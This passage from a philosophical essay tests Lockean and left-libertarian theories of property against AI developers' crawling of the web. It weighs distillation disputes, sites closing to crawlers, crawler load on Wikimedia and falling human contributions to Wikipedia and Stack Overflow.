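Otsuka measures shares by the opportunity they give people to live equally well. If Ruth had a bad back and couldn't farm, ten acres would not be enough for her. Otsuka suggests that an island's beaches might go to disabled people, who could then let the farmers use them in exchange for food.

Spafford also arrives at equal shares, but by criticising a proposal of Bas van der Vossen's. Van der Vossen thinks the proviso protects people from depending on any particular person's will, and that a competitive labour market can do this as well as spare land can. If two farmers would each hire Ruth, she depends on neither of them. Spafford replies that one of the farmers now depends on the other. The second farmer may fence the last land only if the first is willing to hire Ruth, so the first controls what the second may own.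 Adding a third farmer wouldn't help, because the same dependence would reappear further back in the line. Spafford concludes that people must leave some land for latecomers, and that nothing justifies making the latecomers' share smaller than anyone else's. The argument shows how strict van der Vossen's idea of dependence is. Someone could adopt a looser idea and still hold that a competitive labour market satisfies the proviso. Competition among several AI companies might then protect a user whom one of them cuts off.

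Other libertarians deny that anyone has a basic equal right to raw materials, as Eric Mack does in a 2012 symposium on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. If Mack is right, the ten owe Ruth no share of anything, and at most some protection against being worse off. The other common complaint is that the bargain is one-sided. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a blog post on Otsuka's book of the same name, suggests that the bargain gives egalitarians nearly everything they want and libertarians almost nothing.

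Equal shares apply less easily to a crawl than to an island. Vallentyne and colleagues limit them to things that no person has transformed, and people wrote the web. They also report that Steiner counts the genetic information people are born with as a natural resource, so information can be a natural resource if nobody made it. Facts such as the boiling point of water might qualify. But each person can have the whole of a fact, so facts don't need to be divided into equal shares unless somebody closes off access. A left-libertarian would have more questions for a developer about the land, minerals and energy behind its data centres.

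Steiner also holds that a title to something people have made is only as good as the titles to whatever went into it. On this view, a model's developer would have to show that it was entitled to use each training page, and any value it added later would not make up for lacking that entitlement.

### Who can tell whether enough is left?

Varden objects that ordinary people can't apply any version of the proviso. Locke lets everyone enforce the law of nature, so Ruth should be able to work out for herself whether the ten have left her a fair share. But what counts as a resource depends on what people know. A mountain full of iron was not a source of iron until somebody discovered the metal, and that knowledge was the product of the discoverer's labour. If discoverers have to share their knowledge, they lose the fruits of their work and some of their freedom to choose what to work on. If they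 may keep it to themselves, everyone else depends on the discoverers to learn what a fair share is.

The discoverers also gain power over other people's property. Suppose a geologist looks for oil and finds it under a farmer's field. On an equal-share view, the field is now worth far more than the farmer's share, and the farmer may have to give up most of it because of the geologist's choice of research project. Varden considers letting people appoint an expert to do the calculation, but someone who can't do it can't check the expert either, and would need a second expert to check the first.

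On the web, old forum posts about dishwashers were worth little as raw material until researchers found that models learn from such text. A crawler copying the same posts now takes something more valuable. The companies whose takings are in question also hold the knowledge needed to assess them. The AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the particular sites it crawled, so a later collector can't compare what is left with what was there before.

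Varden is right that the proviso can't work as a rule that each person applies alone. Varden holds that a limit on property has to be enforceable, so it isn't sufficient that the ten may in fact have left enough if nobody can prove it. The objection is much weaker where there are courts and regulators, because a public body bound by law could require the facts, and Ruth would then depend on the law instead of on the geologist. It also seems fair that whoever claims a right to exclude everyone else should have to produce the evidence for it. A lower standard would help too. Crooked Timber points out that people need to know much less to apply a fixed minimum than an equal share. Nozick's proviso requires more knowledge, since somebody has to estimate how each person would have fared in a world that never existed.

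The readings therefore call for different facts about a developer.

| Reading | Baseline | Evidence that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Waldron: only waste and charity limit a taking | None | Useful material perishes in the developer's hands, or it refuses help to someone in desperate need |
| Traditional: leaving enough is necessary | What people could gather before the developer's taking | Later collectors find less, or worse, because of earlier crawls |
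| Nozick: nobody may end up worse off | A world without appropriation, on Milburn's interpretation | A particular person has lost the free use of something, and neither gains nor compensation cover the loss |
| Gordon: creators may not harm others' claim to the common | A world in which the work never existed | People have come to need the model in order to use the common as well as before, and the developer shuts them out |
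| Steiner and Otsuka: equal shares | An equal division of what nobody made | The developer holds more than its share of natural resources and hasn't paid for the excess |

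## Copying, exclusive claims and what later collectors can gather

Most of these readings concern what a developer has taken from other people, and a developer can answer that it took nothing. The man who drinks from a river in Locke's example leaves slightly less water for others, but ten thousand crawlers could save the same forum post and it would still be there for the next one.

### The whole river

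Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, argues along these lines for intellectual property in general. Moore holds that a person who works on something gains a weak claim to control it, and the claim becomes a property right if it leaves nobody worse off. Moore tests this by comparing other people's positions just before and just after someone creates a work and keeps it from them. A cook who invents a recipe for spicy noodles and keeps it secret passes the test, because other people are no less able to make the noodles than they were before.

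A developer seems to pass Moore's test both in copying pages and in keeping exclusive control of the model's weights. Saving a page takes nothing from its other readers, and keeping the model secret leaves everyone where they were, since the model didn't exist before. Moore's test is also stricter than Nozick's comparison with a world without property, so a developer who passes it can claim to have met a demanding standard.

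But Moore counts opportunities as part of a person's position, which is a problem for the developer. Moore imagines two programmers writing nearly identical software at the same time. One has a distribution contract that lets him swamp the market, and the other loses her expected sales, so he seems to have made her worse off and to have no title. Moore replies that her chance of profit always depended on a market in which a rival might beat her, and so was worth less than the profit itself. That reply doesn't help the developer against a later collector, whose chance to gather pages came from the sites being open, not from anything the first developers did.

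Moore's comparison would still leave out most of the later collector's loss because it stops just after the crawl, and a site crawled on Monday may not start blocking crawlers until the following spring. A comparison that stops this early would also find that dropping a lit match in a dry forest makes nobody worse off, because the fire has not yet spread. To protect latecomers at all, the proviso needs a comparison that runs long enough to include them.

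*Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (Chatterjee, 2022) responds to an objection by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Locke let people own parts of the common because they couldn't use them otherwise, and Shiffrin argues that this reason never applies to texts and ideas, which everyone can use at once. Chatterjee answers that people need Locke's justification only for things they remove from the common, and that copyright removes nothing. If two poets who have never seen each other's work write the same poem, each may publish it and each has a copyright. Patents do remove something, because a second inventor who works out the same machine alone, with just as much labour, still may not build it without the first inventor's permission.

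This suggests that a good test for developers is whether other people can still go back to the common and make the same thing for themselves. The weights seem to pass, since nobody needs OpenAI's permission to train an equally good model on the same pages. Chatterjee, who finds Locke's theory of property implausible in general and asks only which rights would fit it, holds that a right that removes nothing from the common trivially satisfies the proviso. But while a second poet needs little more than a language and something to write about, a second developer needs billions of pages, and its freedom to train a rival model is of little use if the best pages have closed.

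Lunney (2019), in *A Natural Right to Copy*, argues that the proviso itself depends on copying. Locke assures latecomers that they have lost nothing, because they can farm the land that is left. But people learn to farm by imitating others, so the assurance holds only if they are free to copy. This establishes less than Lunney claims, because a latecomer needs to copy a neighbour's ploughing in order to farm, but not the neighbour's poems. The argument therefore supports a developer's freedom to learn patterns from a page better than its freedom to keep the whole page. A natural right to copy would also belong to people who want to copy the developer.

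### What the developer keeps from others

None of this shows that a developer meets the proviso, because copying isn't appropriation unless the copier also excludes other people. Common Crawl copies billions of pages and gives them away, so it has appropriated nothing. Most commercial developers do exclude people by keeping their datasets secret. Many also keep their weights secret, and some forbid customers to train rival models on the answers they buy.

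A secret dataset usually leaves the common as it was, since a rival can gather the same pages while they remain online. But if a repair forum shuts down and the only surviving copy of its posts sits on one company's servers, that company's secrecy keeps the posts from everyone else, much as in Nozick's case of the last water hole. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because developers don't name the sites they crawled. Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) points out that buyers can't judge a dataset without examining it, and that anyone who can examine it can copy it.

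Closed weights are easier to defend because developers protect them largely through trade secret law, which leaves rivals more room than patent law does. In a 1974 decision that Chatterjee quotes, the US Supreme Court noted that trade secret law lets people discover a secret "by fair and honest means", such as independent creation or reverse engineering. So a rival may train an equally good model, or study the first one from outside and figure out how it works.

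Shiffrin would still object. She compares an author's wording to a convenient new path up a mountain whose peak everyone owns. The path's maker may ask to be paid for the work, but shouldn't be able to keep people off it indefinitely. A chatbot is a similar path to facts that everyone owns. Chatterjee replies that copyright lets anyone build an identical path. The same reply works for closed weights, provided that newcomers can still gather the training data to build their own models.

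Terms of service are harder to defend because they restrict some of what trade secret law permits. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. These bans apply to answers people have already received, not to the pages or the weights, and labour gives the developer only a weak claim to those answers.

### Distillation and the seeds of an apple

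The terms target distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the disputes are about distilling someone else's.

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which would breach OpenAI's terms. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on American companies'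 work. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Critics replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

Lunney compares selling a novel to selling an apple. A farmer who sells an apple can't stop the buyer from planting its seeds unless the buyer has promised not to, and Lunney thinks Locke gives a novelist no more control than that. Locke uses labour to explain how people come to own a thing, but he says nothing about rights they might keep after selling it. On this view, a customer who pays for an answer may likewise train on it.

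But Lunney lets sellers ask for a promise, and developers do ask for one in their terms. Anthropic therefore has a good complaint against a customer who breaks terms they agreed to, and a better one against someone who lied to open an account. If a company merely found answers from OpenAI's models on public web pages, OpenAI has no such complaint, because the company promised nothing.

If the wrong lies in ignoring somebody's terms, developers who scrape face the same objection. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned pictures that researchers drew from Common Crawl for training image models. They read the terms of the fifty sites that supplied the most pictures in an English-language sample. Sites whose terms forbid scraping supplied 60% of the pictures from those fifty. A developer can say that its crawler never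 clicked to accept any terms, whereas a customer with an account did. That matters in contract law but not to Locke's argument about labour, because the scraper and the distiller have both used other people's work to save themselves the trouble of producing it.

Distillation also isn't theft just because the developer loses income to the distiller. Lunney recalls a 1410 case in which two Gloucester grammar school masters sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and driven down their fees. They lost, although the rival had presumably benefited from their showing that people there would pay for schooling. Lunney adds that competitors nearly always copy something. Kellogg, for example, made its shredded wheat look and taste like Nabisco's because Nabisco's was selling well.

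The best argument a developer can cite against distillers is Locke's criticism of the man who covets his neighbour's improved plot (§34). That criticism assumes the man has equally good land available, so whether it applies to distillers depends on the state of the web. While rivals can still gather pages as good as the developer's, a ban on distillation only requires them to do their own work. If they can no longer gather such pages, the answers of existing models may be the best material left, and a ban would then leave them with nothing comparable to train on.

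### A model that nobody runs

Since files don't rot, the waste limit has so far seemed to restrict developers very little. But Locke also wrote that a person has "no Right, farther than his Use" (§37). Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* takes this to mean that other people may use a thing when doing so doesn't interfere with the owner's labour. It notes that American law gives owners much more control, generally forbidding even harmless use of their property without permission. Gordon also reads Locke as giving owners a duty to share what would otherwise go to waste. Damstedt's *Limiting Locke* (2003) uses Locke's natural law to justify fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

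Nearly everyone can use a non-rival good without leaving less of it for others. Suppose a developer charges $20 a month for a model that costs it $2 a month per user to run. A student who would pay $5 goes without, although serving her would cost only $2. Economists call this a deadweight loss, but it isn't obvious that Locke would call it waste. Nothing has perished, as venison does when it rots before anyone eats it. The student's unasked questions are more like empty seats on a bus, which nobody can use once the bus has left. If that kind of loss counted as waste, every price above cost would break Locke's limit. Locke let a man sell his surplus and keep the money, so he is unlikely to have meant anything so strict.

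The limit is more plausible where the owner makes no use of the thing at all. A company may retire a model, keep the weights on a disk and let nobody run them. Locke said that anyone could take over a fenced plot if its grass was rotting on the ground (§38), and retired weights are a developer's closest equivalent. The company might answer that releasing the old weights would reveal methods it still uses or let criminals misuse them. Either could be a good reason to keep them private. Without such a reason, the company seems to have no use of its own to protect.

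### What a later collector finds

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured part of what remains for later collectors by checking the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 sites behind common training datasets. One of these datasets is C4, which Google researchers drew from a 2019 crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, site owners fully closed about 5% of C4's text to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

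The difference between 5% and 28% matters because Locke asks for "as good" as well as "enough". A latecomer could still gather 95% of the text, but the missing 5% came disproportionately from regularly updated sites. These files and terms are only requests, so a latecomer that obeys them loses much more than one that ignores them.

The 60% figure from Lee and colleagues is a year newer, but it covers pictures instead of text and counts terms of service instead of robots.txt. The fifty sites supplied about 45% of the sample, so terms of service forbade scraping for at least roughly a quarter of all the pictures. Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 122 million English-captioned pictures in the full list carry a copyright notice or claim in the caption, the picture itself or the file's metadata. These signs rarely overlap, so a later collector who wants to respect owners' wishes has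 to check all three places, and software for finding watermarks did badly on ordinary web pictures.

CommonPool also shows how much material disappears from the web. Researchers published it in 2023 as a list of web addresses without the pictures, so every user has to download them. In the portion of 12.8 million that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, only 9.8 million could still be downloaded. Links die for many reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shop changing its catalogue, so this doesn't show that crawlers did the damage. But nearly a quarter of the pictures are no longer available to a latecomer with the same list.

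Network providers can block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them. More than a million existing customers had already switched on a similar block. The new default covers owners who have never thought about the matter, so some of the newly closed sites belong to people with no objection to training. It also shuts newcomers' crawlers out of more sites than Google's, because few owners will block Google's search crawler, which brings them visitors.

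Some sites block crawlers and then sell access. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list deals from 2020 to 2025, including more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to the newspaper publisher News Corp, about $60 million a year from Google to Reddit, and at least $16 million a year from OpenAI to the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith. A newcomer that had to match just these three deals would pay about $126 million a year. Most of the listed licences are non-exclusive, so the seller can license the same archive to the newcomer. The main exception is the News Corp deal, which they mark as exclusive.

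An exclusive licence is rather like a patent, since it shuts out other collectors however much labour they are willing to do. But it covers News Corp's own articles, which were never held in common, so the proviso gives a newcomer no claim to them. The facts in the articles remain free, and a newcomer can look for them elsewhere.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite an estimate that foundation models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. Developers could point to how much remains, but most of it is in private databases and behind logins, so it has not been left in common.

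The closures also affect collectors who don't train models. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, saves copies of web pages so that people can see what a site used to look like. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the archive from saving almost anything except Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the saved copies. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* had also restricted the archive out of concern about AI scraping. Historians lose a source for what a newspaper's front page said on a particular day, although the restrictions were not aimed at them.

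### Who closed the sites

A developer can deny responsibility for all this because the owners chose to close their sites. Moore insists that any fair comparison must take people's free choices into account. Someone who throws their own dinner into a vat of acid can't complain that a neighbour with two dinners has harmed them by refusing to share. Likewise, an owner who closes a site can't blame the developer for the closure. But the historian and the later collector didn't close anything, so the developer needs a different answer to their complaint.

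Suppose a farmer lets people walk across her field, but puts up a fence after a coach company starts bringing four hundred tourists a day. A villager who used to cross twice a week can no longer do so. The farmer was entitled to fence her field and hasn't wronged the villager. But the company made money from the crossings and could have foreseen the fence, so it can't reasonably deny any part in the villager's loss.

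When a website closes to crawlers after developers have scraped it, the developers' share of the blame depends on why the owner closed it. If their crawlers ignored robots.txt or overloaded the server, most of the blame falls on them. If the crawlers did little harm and the owner restricted access in order to sell it, later collectors should complain to the owner. Reddit is closer to this second case, although access to it became valuable only because developers wanted its content. Where Cloudflare's default closed a site whose owner never considered the question, Cloudflare bears some of the responsibility.

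But all of these fields are private, and the villager only ever had permission to cross them. The proviso protects what people may take from the common, but it doesn't guarantee that owners will keep giving permission. If the illustrator who drew Faustus blocks every crawler from a personal website, later collectors lose nothing they had a right to, no matter who provoked the block.

But a block on crawlers can cover public-domain works as well as a site's own writing. A university library that blocks crawlers withholds its scan of the 1604 *Doctor Faustus* along with its staff's essays. Later collectors have as good a right to Marlowe's play as the first developers had, so the proviso applies. It is easy to satisfy here because dozens of other sites carry the play. It is much harder to satisfy for a parish register or an 1880 local newspaper that is online in only one place. If crawlers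 drove that one site to close, they left later collectors with less of the common, even though the library's staff made the decision to close it.

The first developers also keep what they gathered before the closures. OpenAI's collection for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about 2013, when few site owners had reason to turn away a crawler gathering training data. OpenAI doesn't stop anyone from visiting those sites today, but it has much the same advantage as if it did. Whether this advantage counts against OpenAI's title to the data depends on how far its own crawling led to the closures. No public record shows this for OpenAI or any other developer, because thousands of crawlers visit the same sites.

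### What stays open

Later collectors can recover some of the material that sites have closed off. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls online, and unlike CommonPool it stores the pages themselves. So a newcomer can still download many forum posts and news reports as they stood before their sites began blocking crawlers. The copies contain nothing the sites have published since then.

Ai2's Dolma 3 Pool is a little over a quarter the size of the corpus used to train DeepSeek's V4. That is enough to train a useful model, though probably not one as good as V4. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that free collections like Dolma compete with paid ones and hold down the price of data, which helps even newcomers who buy licences.

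Open-weight models are the other large source of training data. DeepSeek V4's licence lets anyone use it for almost any purpose, so a newcomer can distil it without breaching an agreement with DeepSeek. V4's answers can replace many pages of explanation and code. They are a poor substitute for rare facts, recent events or the exact words people posted, so they are more useful to a company building a model than to a historian.

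These open releases come from DeepSeek, Ai2 and Common Crawl, and it isn't obvious that a company with closed weights may take credit for them. Moore would probably let it. In discussing the two programmers, Moore holds that it doesn't matter whether the person who caused a loss makes up for it or the wider system does, as long as nobody ends up worse off. That fits the purpose of the proviso, which is to protect latecomers rather than to punish those who came first. But it makes the closed company's title depend on other people's generosity. If the open releases stopped next year, the company would have a weaker claim to its weights even if it had done nothing new.

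For now, a newcomer can train a model on old crawls and Dolma 3, then improve it with V4's answers. That is arguably enough, but harder to call as good as what the first developers gathered while the best-maintained sites were still open.

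## Whether the shared web is still being replenished

A model trained on old crawls can explain how to descale a 2019 dishwasher, but not what the error codes mean on one released next spring. Someone has to work those out and post them publicly. What a later collector can gather therefore depends on both how fast people add to the web and how many sites have closed.

Rain refills Locke's river no matter what the drinkers do, but the web is replenished only while people have reasons to write for strangers. A developer could weaken those reasons without removing any pages.

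### A stock that people refill

Suppose a forum has 10,000 useful answers about household appliances. Each year a tenth of them go out of date as manufacturers discontinue machines, and members write 1,000 new ones, so the number stays the same. Then half the visitors start asking a chatbot instead, and members post only 500 new answers a year. After five years the forum has about 7,950 useful answers, and the number eventually settles near 5,000, even though nobody has deleted anything and every old post is as easy to copy as before. In general, if people add n answers a year and a fraction d of the stock goes out of date each year, the stock settles at n/d.

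Botero Arcila explains why scholars of open commons seldom worried about this. Opening a resource to everyone makes sense if the benefits of wide use outweigh the congestion and pollution it causes, and information usually passes that test easily. Botero Arcila thinks generative AI could change the balance if it crowds or spoils the sources it draws on. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* (2023) contains an early version of the same worry, that models depend on the commons but may discourage people from contributing to it and "dilute" it with synthetic text.

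Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association, describe how AI could reduce the contributions that sustain Wikipedia. Volunteers write articles, search engines send readers to them, and some of those readers become volunteers or donate. If AI systems answer readers' questions first, fewer people visit, and fewer go on to write or give. Crawlers also make the site more expensive to run. The argument depends on every step, but a site can lose readers without losing writers, and Tarkowski and Valdelli themselves call the effect on editors more hypothetical than the rest.

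### What crawlers cost a site

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled without trouble. But many people also played a ninety-minute video of a 1980 debate, and for about an hour some of the site's network connections filled up and pages loaded slowly. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that the Wikimedia Foundation normally has room for such surges, but programs collecting pictures for AI had used up much of it. Bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024.

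Crawlers' requests also cost more to serve, on average, than people's. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but a page that nobody has opened for a while has to come from a main data centre, which is more expensive. People tend to read the same few articles, while a crawler works through all of them. Mueller and colleagues found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the expensive requests. On those figures, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

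HaeB, a volunteer on *The Signpost*, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors publish, objected in a comment beneath Kolbe, Bri and HaeB (2025), *The "bigg" bosses*, that this is less alarming than it sounds. HaeB noted that bots already made about 27% of page views in December 2020, before the AI boom, and that even a perfectly polite crawler would visit obscure pages more often than people do. HaeB had seen no attempt to calculate the extra cost and suspected that it was a tiny part of the Foundation's budget. HaeB also blamed the Foundation for some of the image scraping, because it offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download but had offered nothing similar for its images in over a decade, so anyone who wanted them had to scrape them. Mueller replied that bots also scrape text that they could download in bulk.

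Tarkowski and Valdelli report that views by crawlers that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and were down to 3.5 billion in March 2026. But views by automated visitors that don't identify themselves rose from an average of 0.9 billion a month when the Foundation began counting them in 2021 to 4.5 billion in September 2025.

It is hard to tell who sends the crawlers. Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, said that most of the traffic bearing the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers came from other companies' servers. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, add that several teams at one large company may collect the same data without knowing about each other. A developer whose crawler behaves well can therefore fairly object to being blamed just because its name appears in a server log.

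Small sites have less capacity to absorb bot traffic. Pratt Institute, a New York college, reports that disguised bots sent nearly a million requests a day, or about eleven a second, to a database belonging to one of its research labs. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes volunteer software projects struggling with the same problem. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab surveyed 43 museums, libraries, archives and similar collections. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots gathering AI training data. The survey shows that some collections of rare material are affected, but it can't show how common the problem is, because institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer and respondents were guessing at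 the bots' purpose.

Server capacity is rival, unlike the pages, so a crawler that slows a site for other people takes something from them. This is the link where a developer's own conduct matters most directly, and it is also the easiest to fix. Lavagetto told other site owners that seven lines of code would stop most of their crawler problems, although the Foundation's own filters once blocked images for a legitimate editor.

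### Readers who don't arrive

Wikipedia's human audience is shrinking. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024 (cited by Pew Research Center). Tarkowski and Valdelli give the same percentage for the year to January 2026, and report that search engines supplied 36% of human traffic in 2025, down from 48% in 2022. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation (2026) calls the change "not a temporary phenomenon, but a structural shift".

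None of these figures shows that AI caused the fall. They also depend on distinguishing people from bots that imitate them, so a better filter can lower the human count even if nobody has left.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most traffic to the German and French editions comes from Europe. So the researchers compared search engine visits to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles before and after May 2024.

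The average English article had 4,222 search visits a month in the five months before the change and 3,559 in the eight months after it, or 84.3% of the earlier figure. Its German counterpart went from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. The German decline is an estimate of how much the English articles would have declined without the Overviews. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 0.945, so the Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5.5%. The comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

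Most of the fall in English search visits therefore happened in German too, where Google wasn't yet showing the summaries by default. Some of it may be seasonal, because the earlier period was mostly winter. The estimate also depends on the two editions moving in step if the summaries hadn't been introduced. A test with a false starting date in March 2024 found no effect, as it should. But the result stays statistically clear only if any later drift between the editions was less than about 40% of the largest drift before May, or 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. Still, the loss among people who saw a summary was probably larger than 5%, because Google showed summaries for only some searches and many readers of the English edition live outside the United States.

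Google, however, argues that the summaries help people find useful pages and may send publishers more traffic overall. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes the study's measure of referrals.

An essay in The Signpost (2026) offers a different explanation for the 23% fall in Wikipedia's visits between 2022 and 2025. Its author doubts that AI summaries are the reason and sees a generational shift instead. Tarkowski and Valdelli also think Wikipedia lost younger people by staying with text when social media moved to video. AI summaries and a generational shift could both have contributed, but a 5% loss of search visits leaves most of the 23% fall unexplained. Google had also been using Wikipedia's text to answer some questions since 2012, in panels beside its search results, long before it had a chatbot.

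Evidence about chatbots themselves is thinner. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, found that articles resembling what ChatGPT writes lost more views after its launch in November 2022 than articles that don't. People may have been asking ChatGPT instead, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly interest in their subjects fades. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight drop in views of some scientific topics in late 2024 but does not determine the cause.

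### From reader to editor

404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". That is plausible, but not every lost visitor would have become a volunteer. Someone who wants to know when Marlowe died will read one line and leave, whether the line is on Wikipedia or in Google's summary. Someone who reads the whole article and notices a mistake is more likely to become an editor, and less likely to be satisfied with a summary. But people who come for one fact sometimes stay. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that clicks from one article to another make up roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic, so losing a brief visit can also mean losing the clicks that would have followed it.

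The best evidence that writers respond to the size of their audience is much older than ChatGPT. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011) found that contributors outside the block, in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. They could still edit as before, but many of their readers and fellow editors had gone. A 5% loss of search visits is unlikely to have a comparable effect, because the block removed a large part of the community overnight, including people who wrote for the site as well as people who read it.

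Studies of Wikipedia have so far found little sign that contributions have declined since ChatGPT's release. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from places where ChatGPT was available with six from places where it wasn't. The number of editors changed significantly in only five of the twelve, and three of those were editions without ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues found inconclusive evidence that articles resembling ChatGPT's output, especially new ones, were receiving fewer edits.

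Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed English Wikipedia's edits from January 2001 to July 2025 in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. Editors have long been doing less coordination work, such as settling policy, relative to writing articles, and a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of that work. This trend began well before ChatGPT's launch. Reeves and colleagues found short-term changes after the launch, but little evidence that generative AI had altered the long-run course.

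This is reassuring for those who fear that the encyclopedia is already declining, but the method could miss some harm. Part of it compares discussion and policy pages with articles, so that comparison wouldn't show a decline that affected them all equally. The data also stop a little over a year after Google introduced its summaries in the United States, and Lyu and colleagues warn that contributors may react more slowly than readers. Long-standing editors may continue for years after new ones stop joining.

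### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, found that within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had fallen by 25% relative to comparison sites. These were similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

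The comparison with other sites matters because Stack Overflow's activity was falling before ChatGPT existed, and newcomers had long complained that moderators closed their questions too readily. An old decline could not by itself explain a sudden gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites. Many of its moderators went on strike over AI policy in June 2023, after the six months that the study covers. The strike makes it harder to attribute the site's later figures to AI alone.

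Del Rio-Chanona et al. found no significant change in the quality of Stack Overflow posts, as measured by users' votes. This suggests that ChatGPT was replacing good questions along with bad ones, rather than mainly removing duplicates. The study also found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) instead found the losses concentrated among newer users.

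Burtch and co-authors found no decline in Reddit's software developer communities up to March 2023, and they suggest that social ties protected them. People may go to Reddit to hear what other programmers think, but they usually go to Stack Overflow just to get their code working. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study by Zhang and co-authors, which found that exposure to Google's AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit. They suggest that Reddit gained because Google often cites it, following the two companies' data-sharing agreement. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI answers reduce activity on the sites they draw from. A site can gain if the answer sends people there and they find something to do when they arrive.

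Programmers on Stack Overflow still had problems to solve, but they took them to a chatbot instead. Anyone can read an exchange about a bug on a public forum, and any crawler can copy it, but an exchange with a chatbot stays between the programmer and the company that runs it. That company may be able to train on the exchange, while a later collector can't. So some of what used to go into the common now goes to the first developers, although each programmer has only asked a question in private. Of all the changes in this chain, this shift comes closest to leaving later collectors with less than the first ones had.

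### Text that nobody wrote

Machine-written pages could replace the ones people stop writing. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the American marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl through software that guesses whether a machine wrote them. The software classed about half of the recent ones as machine-written, though the share had stopped growing by the middle of 2024. The sample consists of articles such as news stories, guides and product reviews, not forum posts or encyclopedia entries, and the result depends on the detector's accuracy.

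Wikipedia has had much less AI-generated text. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) calibrated two detectors to a 1% false positive rate on articles from before ChatGPT, then ran them on new ones. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and a smaller share of German, French and Italian ones.

Machine-written text burdens volunteers because checking an article takes far longer than generating one. Reviewers used to rely on quick signs of care, such as clean grammar and tidy references, but language models produce these whether or not the content is true. After long arguments, English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to bar text generated by language models. When reviewers' time is scarce, a flood of machine-written articles can leave a commons worse off.

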